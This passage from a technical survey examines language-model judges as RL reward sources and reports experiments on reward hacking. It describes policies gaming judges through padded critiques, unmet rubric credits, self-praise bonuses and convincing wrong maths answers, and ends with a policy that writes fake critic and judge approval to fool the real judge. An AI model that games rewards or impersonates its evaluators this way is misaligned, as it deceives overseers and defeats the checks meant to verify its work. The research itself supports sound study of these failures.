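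Human reasons are expensive to collect, and Wang, Wang and colleagues had them for only 36,000 of their 164,000 pairs. For the rest, they used a scalar model to predict how well a critique would have matched human reasons, and kept retraining it as the judge changed. The judge also learned to hack this reward. It produced far too many critiques when the score counted only how many human arguments were covered. After the team also penalised surplus arguments, the judge eventually repeated the same critique until they added a check for repetition.

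### What the judges did for policies

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had learned basic instruction following. Each went through 90 steps of GRPO, one with the verdict-only judge and one with the judge that had also learned from reasons. On Arena-Hard-V2, the results were:

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
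| Before GRPO | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Verdict-only judge | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Judge trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The 7-point gain in creative writing is well outside the benchmark's error margins of about 2 points, but the margins overlap on hard prompts. These margins don't cover variation between training runs, and the paper doesn't name the model that graded the answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a verdict-only judge fails to check. If so, part of the gain may come from following instructions more closely rather than from better prose.

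Wang, Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter policy and 100 steps of GRPO. Four language models compared the two final policies directly on Arena-Hard-V2:

| Grader | Policy from judge trained on reasons wins (%) | Policy from verdict-only judge wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2 | 41.6 |
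| Average | 52.3 | 39.4 |

All four graders rank the same policy first, but its lead ranges from 5 to 23 points. That policy also wrote shorter responses, so the graders weren't simply rewarding length. Using several graders is better than relying on one, but the Meta and Yale experiment showed that text that fools one model can fool another. Neither Alibaba team reports human ratings of its policies.

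A test that checked judges' choices against an answer key, without training a policy, gives some support for training judges on reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues had each judge pick the best of eight programs for each problem in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. The judge trained on reasons picked a working program for 141 of the 164 problems. The verdict-only judge did so for 123, slightly fewer than a single attempt would solve without any judge. On MATH-500, the gap between the two judges was under two points.

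In both policy experiments, the judge with better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts, so either the reasons or the accuracy could explain the better policy. Lai and colleagues instead compared two judges with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 74.1%, with mismatched reasons for 40% of its right verdicts. The 32-billion-parameter thinking judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* scored 74.7%, with mismatched reasons for 59% of its right verdicts. The researchers then used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving with the smaller judge and collapsed with the larger one. The result is consistent with reasons mattering separately from accuracy, but it doesn't establish this, because the judges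 also differ in size and training.

The least favourable evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*. They trained 12-billion-parameter judges with both Alibaba methods and with a method of their own, then used each judge to train a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps:

| Source of rewards | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard-V2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
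| Verdict-only judge | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Method of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Method of Wang, Wang and colleagues | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Neither Alibaba method did clearly better than verdict-only training. Li, Wang and colleagues had an interest in their rivals doing badly, and their comparison was slightly uneven. The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues needs human reasons for every pair, so its judge learned from 12,000 pairs while the others learned from 60,000. That judge still matched the verdict-only one, which is respectable, but the other Alibaba method used all 60,000 pairs and gained at most half a point.

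EnGRICH makes fuller use of the human critiques. A helper model learns from them to list the points that a good critique of each pair should cover, then marks each point as covered, missing or wrong. These marks set the reward, and when every attempt in a group reaches the wrong verdict, the judge also revises one attempt using the marks. The improvement on IFEval is the most convincing result in the table because a program checks whether the policy followed each instruction, though it comes from one training run by the team that designed the method.

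### Reasoning length and the models that match reasons

None of these experiments held the length of the judge's reasoning constant during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues limited judges to five reasons when measuring rationale consistency but not in training, and their reward never falls when a judge adds another reason at the end of its list. The judge with the better reasons may therefore also have written more. Li, Wang and colleagues came closest to controlling for length, because their judges wrote critiques of similar length on HelpSteer3 regardless of how they were trained. EnGRICH's advantage over the verdict-only judge therefore probably came from the content of the critiques.

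More reasoning often gives a judge better reasons. Lai and colleagues measured the share of right verdicts on HelpSteer3 that came with mismatched reasons. Switching from the answer-only to the thinking version of a model cut that share from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for a small Qwen3 model, but raised it from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

All of these measurements depend on another language model to match the reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this step on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. GPT-5-mini was right on 24, about chance, when it judged directly whether a critique was sound, and on 42 when it could compare the critique with the human one, so most of the accuracy came from the human reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that two different matching models gave almost identical scores. The choice between them therefore hardly matters, but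 this doesn't show that either matches reasons as a person would.

The figures from Lai and colleagues depend on a model even more heavily. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and did the matching. For HelpSteer3 it summarised human comments, but for the other two benchmarks it was given only the correct label and had to explain it. This is the same after-the-fact justification the method is meant to discourage in judges. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons of any judge tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, as one would expect from a model graded against its own explanations.

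## Training on rubrics with weaker and stronger judges

A rubric gives the judge a list of criteria written in advance. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but it can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet the criteria and still be worse than before training. In the main experiment on this, a stronger judge greatly reduced the first problem. It also reduced the second, but other models still judged the original model's answers better than those of every trained policy.

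### From criteria to a reward

In the method described in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own rubric, and a judge answers yes or no for each criterion. Criteria have weights, which are negative for things a response should avoid. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge says that the criterion holds and 0 when it doesn't, a common form of the reward is

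$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A made-up rubric for the retirement speech might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Speech A | Speech B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a specific moment with the colleague | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Thanks the colleague for a named project | 3 | No | Yes |
| Lasts under five minutes | 2 | Yes | No |
| Jokes about the colleague's age | −2 | No | Yes |

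Speech A earns 9 of 12 points, or 0.75, and speech B earns 8, or 0.67. If the judge overlooks the joke, speech B gets 10 points and outscores speech A. GRPO then compares these rewards within the group as usual.

### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained separate 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policies on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge for each subject. To choose the judges, they compared candidates' verdicts with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92.1% of both. The Meta and Yale experiment used the same model as its reference evaluator.

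Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They call the share that all three panel members rejected the *exploitation rate*:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge on medical questions at much the same rate as the 7-billion-parameter one.

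The exploitation rate can rise even when the policy isn't getting worse. Once a policy has met the criteria it can meet, few genuine gains are left, so mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new credits. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper reports 25%, which doesn't match its own scores.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By this measure, training with the weak judge still improved on the original policy, but the steps after 200, more than half of the run, brought no further gain.

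Mahmoud and colleagues also had a model classify 53,447 cases in which a judge mistakenly gave credit. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a criterion, even though the judge had instructions to require every part. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

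The panel isn't clearly more accurate than the strong judge. On about 3,200 verdicts per domain from medical and science experts, gpt-oss-120b averaged an F1 score of about 80, and the panel members scored between 79 and 81. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science, so a gap of 4 to 6 points on a fixed test went with a large difference in training results.

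### What made the strong judge stronger

The two judges differ in too many ways to credit the result to reasoning. gpt-oss-120b reasons before it answers and GPT-4o-mini doesn't, although both had to write a short explanation before each verdict. They were also trained differently, and their sizes can't be compared because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o-mini's. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary the strong judge's reasoning effort or report which setting they used.

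Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The smaller gpt-oss-20b agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, less than two percentage points below the 120-billion-parameter version. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters agreed on only 61.9%, because it gave credit far too often.

Reasoning seems to help judges on fixed tests of rubric checking. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 cases in which a judge must decide whether a response meets one criterion, and judges were more accurate when they reasoned explicitly first. On the hard cases, gpt-oss-120b scored 75.9% and GPT-4o 56.0%, while guessing would score 50%. But two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, supplied the labels for those cases, which may favour judges that reason in a similar way.

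Tests against human labels give less reason to expect a large benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language-model judges with two models that return probabilities without writing reasoning. Each of these two models did significantly worse than the language-model judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Raising the language models' reasoning effort didn't change the paper's conclusions.

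A few experiments have trained policies with different rubric judges, and they disagree about size:

- *QUBRIC* (2026) changed only the judge during training and found that one with 32 billion parameters did about as well as one with 235 billion or a Claude Sonnet model.
- *RubricRL* (2025) trained image generators and got better results with larger judges from one family, and the best with OpenAI's o4-mini.
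- *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained a better policy than a larger judge that generated its verdicts.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the length of a judge's reasoning, but the last one suggests that a judge may not have to write anything to provide useful rubric rewards.

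### Knowing when to stop

As with the answer-only judges at Meta and Yale, the weak judge's rewards did not show when to stop training. Having three frontier models check every criterion would reveal the peak, but it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to a prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then measure how likely the same policy would be to write those responses with and without the rubric. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

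$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(y \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\big]$$

Suppose the average log-probability is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the first figure to −0.9 and doesn't change the second, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means the policy has learned to write more as it would if it were given the rubric.

This is a useful target because the policy does much better when it can see the rubric. On medical questions, the panel gave the original model's answers 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to only 0.38 at best.

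In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. For policies of three sizes trained with the weak judge on medical questions, choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, while choosing the one with the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

The signal doesn't capture flaws outside the rubric, because its target is text written to satisfy the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, while the policy's answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

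### What the rubric leaves out

To find those changes, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare the original model with the policy trained on medical questions by the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without rubrics, from 1 to 7, were:

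| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Criteria for what to include had 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a retirement speech should include, such as memories and thanks, than to list every way it could fail. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. Meeting more of the criteria for what to include had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false.

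The panel judged without rubrics, but its preference for the original model wasn't entirely neutral, because it was told to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's answers were only 1.7 times as long as the original's, the overall rating fell by just 0.24. The panel's majority still preferred the original in 57% of the cases with a clear winner under both methods. No doctors or patients compared the answers, so the experiment doesn't show which answers people would find more useful.

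The overall rating fell less with the strong judge (0.95 points on medical questions and 0.31 on science) than with the weak judge (2.26 and 1.65). These figures seem to come from GPT-5.4 alone, which would explain why they differ slightly from the table. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge, the best of the four, won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing the obvious remedy, which is to add more penalties to the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that including weights or criteria for common pitfalls made little difference. However, it tested this on HealthBench, where criteria about what to include have 76% of the weight, so it may have missed much of the benefit.

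### Biases injected into a judge

Real judges have many weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts exploiting a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known weakness. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second looks only for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

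$$R = J + 0.5\,b$$

where $J$ is the ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. The researchers tried each one on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its ordinary rubric score levelled off or fell. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in the other two for the policy to discover it. For the six, they also used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones.

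| Feature and task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Blessings, medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words, medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Format, instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise, medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Training reinforces a feature from the start if it tends to appear in good responses, but the policy takes much longer to find the bonus for a feature that tends to appear in poor ones. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. A short training run can therefore make a judge look safer than it is. For example, both self-praise runs would have shown no reward hacking if they had ended at step 400.

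Self-praise also did the most harm. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an injected bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The policy that learned self-praise on instructions had a similar problem, as its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 31.7 to 23.7. This drop did not show up on Arena-Hard, where the policy scored 10.3 before training and 10.5 after.

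The injected bias was a bonus of 0.5, which is large when the researchers count any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. Natural biases may be weaker or less consistent, but a real judge has more than one.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy can exploit a criterion more easily if meeting it earns the same reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore remove a random part of each rubric at each step. They score all responses in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable.

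To see why this might help, let $w_k\delta_k$ be the number of points by which a response beats its group's average on criterion $k$, and let $u$ be the sum over all criteria. If each criterion has a chance $f$ of being absent, the response's lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two speeches both lead by 4 points, one on a single criterion and the other on four criteria worth a point each. With half the criteria missing, both lead by 2 points on average, but the variance is 4 for the first speech and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a less reliable reward than a response that is better in several ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

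They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference evaluator, on benchmarks with different prompts and rubrics from those in training. These are the average reference scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

| Domain and policy size | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
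| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the late score in these runs, but most of the medical gains are too small to trust. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran nearly every set-up only once. When they ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice, it scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the lower score is no better than the result of training on the full rubric. The 7-point gain for the largest science policy is more convincing.

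Even there, stopping early would have helped more than dropout. The same policy reached 67.5 with the full rubric at around step 200, about 10 points above its late average with dropout. Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak, so it is most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the medical set-up with the inconsistent repeat, and it disappears with the other pair of runs.

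### More rules, more lenient judges

Rubric judges often check a long list of criteria in a single call. The medical training rubrics in the dropout experiment had about 30 each. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can apply the same rule differently when it is also given other rules.

The team, based mainly at Princeton, simplified OpenAI's published rules for its models into a list of 57. Six judges then looked for violations in 500 conversations, first checking one rule at a time and then the whole list at once. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

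Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, nearly always towards leniency. Liao and colleagues also counted how often the verdict on the whole list contradicted the separate verdicts, treating the list as violated if any rule was. This happened in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules and 40–80% when it had 57.

Part of that increase would occur even if longer lists didn't make judges more lenient. If a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation each time it checks a rule, 57 separate checks will produce at least one false report in 68% of conversations. The separate verdicts may therefore be too strict, and there is no answer key to check them against. People could reasonably disagree about another of Liao and colleagues' examples, in which an AI told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a much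 drunker driver. When gpt-oss-120b checked only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it found a violation, but when it had the full list, it called the advice safe.

More structured reasoning did not reliably reduce contradictions. When the prompt required judges to give a verdict on every rule before an overall one, contradictions became less common for three judges, including gpt-oss-120b, but more common for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The judges' overall verdicts almost always followed from the verdicts they had just given on individual rules. The contradictions arose because those individual verdicts had already changed.

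Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full list matched its earlier separate verdicts. The share of conversations with contradictions fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model's reasoning also grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra length helped. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exceptions also helped, without any change to the judge.

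If a training judge becomes too lenient with a long rubric, it will credit criteria that the policy hasn't met. Checking each criterion separately might prevent this, and Pan and colleagues found that it improved accuracy. However, a rubric with 30 criteria would need 30 calls per response, and the benefit may be small. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate checks on expert-labelled medical answers, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Liao and colleagues didn't train policies with their judges, so the effect of this leniency on a policy is still unknown.

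## Maths with hidden answers: single judges and debate

Most of the experiments so far used another language model to evaluate the trained policy, and that model may share the training judge's mistakes. Researchers can avoid this by using maths problems with known answers. They show the judge only the problem and the policy's solution, so the rewards come from the judge alone, and then check the accepted solutions against the answer key.

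Small single judges mostly gave poor results because policies learned to write wrong solutions that the judges accepted. Google DeepMind had more success using extra compute for an opponent that argues against each solution before the judge decides.

### What an answer key can measure

Suppose that a share $a$ of the policy's answers is right, and that the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The judge's acceptance rate then overstates the policy's accuracy by

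$$at + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t)$$

Since $f$ can't exceed 1, the overstatement can't exceed $1-a$. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a judge can overrate it by at most 10 percentage points, but if it is right only 20% of the time, the judge can overrate it by up to 80. A large gap between acceptance and accuracy therefore partly reflects how hard the problems were for the policy.

Hiding the reference answer also makes judging much harder. *ExpRL* (2026) reports that small Qwen3 judges misplaced 36% to 39% of maths solutions without a reference answer, and about 18% when given a correct one.

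Grading against an answer key checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as right. Software also has to find that answer in the text, and it can mark a correct solution wrong. Wang checked 300 solutions that a judge had accepted and the software had marked wrong, and 17 were right.

### A model that judges its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models judge their own answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. The model was then trained with DPO to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its answers to the test questions, up from 72%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

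Because the same model was both policy and judge, it might have become a more lenient judge during training. Zhou checked this with a copy of the judge saved before training. That copy accepted 65% of the untrained policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's, so the answers had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before, and they were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

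They also convinced judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44 | 55 |

The last row comes from the mildest of three runs, and the average over all three was 65%. Because the judges share many errors, requiring a unanimous vote barely improved on Llama alone. Using the unanimous vote as the training reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which had no role in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

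Zhou also told the judge to work out the answer itself and reject the solution if unsure. The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1.2%. Zhou describes an ordinary judge as "anchored" because seeing the policy's answer biases the judge towards accepting it. The de-anchored judge still sees the policy's solution, but the system accepts that solution only if its answer matches the judge's own. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's solution, and accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

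A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. The 4-billion-parameter judge solves 93% of these problems, so it should wrongly accept at most about 7%. When Zhou used the stricter version as the training reward, it accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the test sample, and the acceptance rate did not inflate.

### What the de-anchored reward leaves open

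The 4-billion-parameter model was right 93% of the time as a solver but only 21% of the time as a policy, because Zhou had turned off the policy's thinking mode and made it reply in a fixed format. Zhou did this to keep accuracy low and leave plenty of room for convincing mistakes. When the policies could reason step by step, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and their accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. In one of these runs, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were far fewer of them.

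The de-anchored judge probably also used more compute. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem alone had 2,048 and could reason. Zhou credits the improvement to independence, and the failure of the instruction to recompute suggests that asking for more work isn't enough. But a judge needs enough tokens to work out a reliable answer of its own, so the effects of independence and reasoning length are hard to separate here.

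The remedy also requires that the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and compared their verdicts with the results of hidden tests. When judges committed to their own solution first, the overstatement fell from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

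The de-anchored reward didn't make the policy better at maths either, as accuracy stayed about the same. But even training directly on the answer key raised accuracy by only 3 points, so runs this short could hardly have shown an improvement. Reward hacking wasn't inevitable, since two of the five runs with the Gemma policy showed no inflation, while the other three showed clear inflation.

### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

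Wang kept the judges separate from the policies and tested whether a better judge is harder to exploit. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Wang trained the policies on GSM8K with GRPO, using 12 policy-judge pairings with two to four runs each. All the judges were answer-only.

Wang measured each judge's *discrimination* before training as its AUC, the probability that it scores a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for the smaller policy, which started with 33% accuracy:

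| Judge | Discrimination (AUC) | Wrong answers accepted at the start (%) | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 (%) | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16 | 47 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27 | 86 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28 | 76 | 30 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27 | 89 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45 | 91 | 11 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43 | 99 | 2 |
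| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45 | 99 | 9 |

No judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage in any pairing, and the weakest judges left the policy almost unable to solve the problems.

To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang calculated how much of the room for further mistakes training had used up. If $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers accepted at the start and $f$ the share accepted later, the depth of hacking is

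$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

This is about 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.85 for the OLMo-2 judge of the same size, so size alone is a poor guide across model families. Over the 12 pairings, the policy tended to exploit a judge less deeply when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start (the rank correlation between depth and discrimination was −0.69).

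The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, so the relationship could be anywhere from very strong to weak. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the pairings as independent although they share judges and policies. Wang also considered the rival explanation that what matters is how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Depth correlated less strongly with this gap, at −0.30, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

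One comparison chosen in advance is evidence against the idea that a larger gap between judge and policy protects the judge. The gap was larger for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge than for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, but the smaller policy reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. This comparison covers only two pairings and provides little evidence about judges weaker than their policies. Wang tested only one judge smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

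Flat accuracy is evidence against the judges only if a good reward would have raised it. Wang therefore repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 test problems, so its lack of progress with the judges can be attributed to them. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which isn't distinguishable from zero, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges, although its collapse with the weakest judges can.

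In one accepted solution, the policy correctly works out that three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1. A judge that wrote out the sum might well have caught the mistake, but Wang didn't test thinking judges.

### A single judge that matched the answer key

An answer-only judge can still be a good source of rewards in maths. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model trained a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The results on MATH-500 after 100 steps were:

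| Source of rewards | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random rewards | 72.8 |
| Same 27B model, read as an ordinary answer-only judge | 75.5 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The calibrated judge matched the answer key, and its lead over the ordinary reading of the same model is within the noise. Its AUC on the policy's own answers was 0.956 over the whole run, higher than that of any of Wang's judges before training. That fits the idea that a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters, though this judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy.

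The judge did less well on problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. Training on those alone for 50 steps gave 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be chance. The judge had become overconfident: it gave answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were right. FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, ran each setting once.

Some of the gain may not be new ability. Wang found that early in training a policy's random samples can become much more accurate while its most likely answer hardly improves, because training is only concentrating probability on answers that were already likely. FuturixAI measured accuracy on random samples, so its figures may include some of this effect. The effect would also apply to the answer-key run, so the tie between judge and key is still informative.

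### Adding an opponent

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI agents to argue against each other in short statements while a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find the answer alone could still follow an argument about it.

In 2026, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy this way on competition maths problems. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge can solve about two thirds of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

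In each round, the policy first acts as solver, reasoning in private before writing a solution that the critic and judge can read. The same policy, with a different prompt, then acts as critic and writes a short attack on the solution, again after private reasoning. The judge reads both texts, reasons step by step and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Both rewards update the same weights.

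The baseline is the same arrangement without the critic. It keeps the thinking judge and the eight votes per solution, which are two of the usual ways to use more judge compute. The policy still exploited the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

One exploited problem concerns a boss who puts nine letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary sometimes takes the top letter and types it, and letter 8 is finished by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible for whatever remains. The policy answered 128, because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 has $k+1$ possible places in the order, or it may be done, which gives

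$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

Below its answer, the policy had added imaginary comments from a critic and a judge, including "The logic is sound. Bob [the critic] can't find flaws." The real judge accepted the solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline policy's solutions contained such impersonations.

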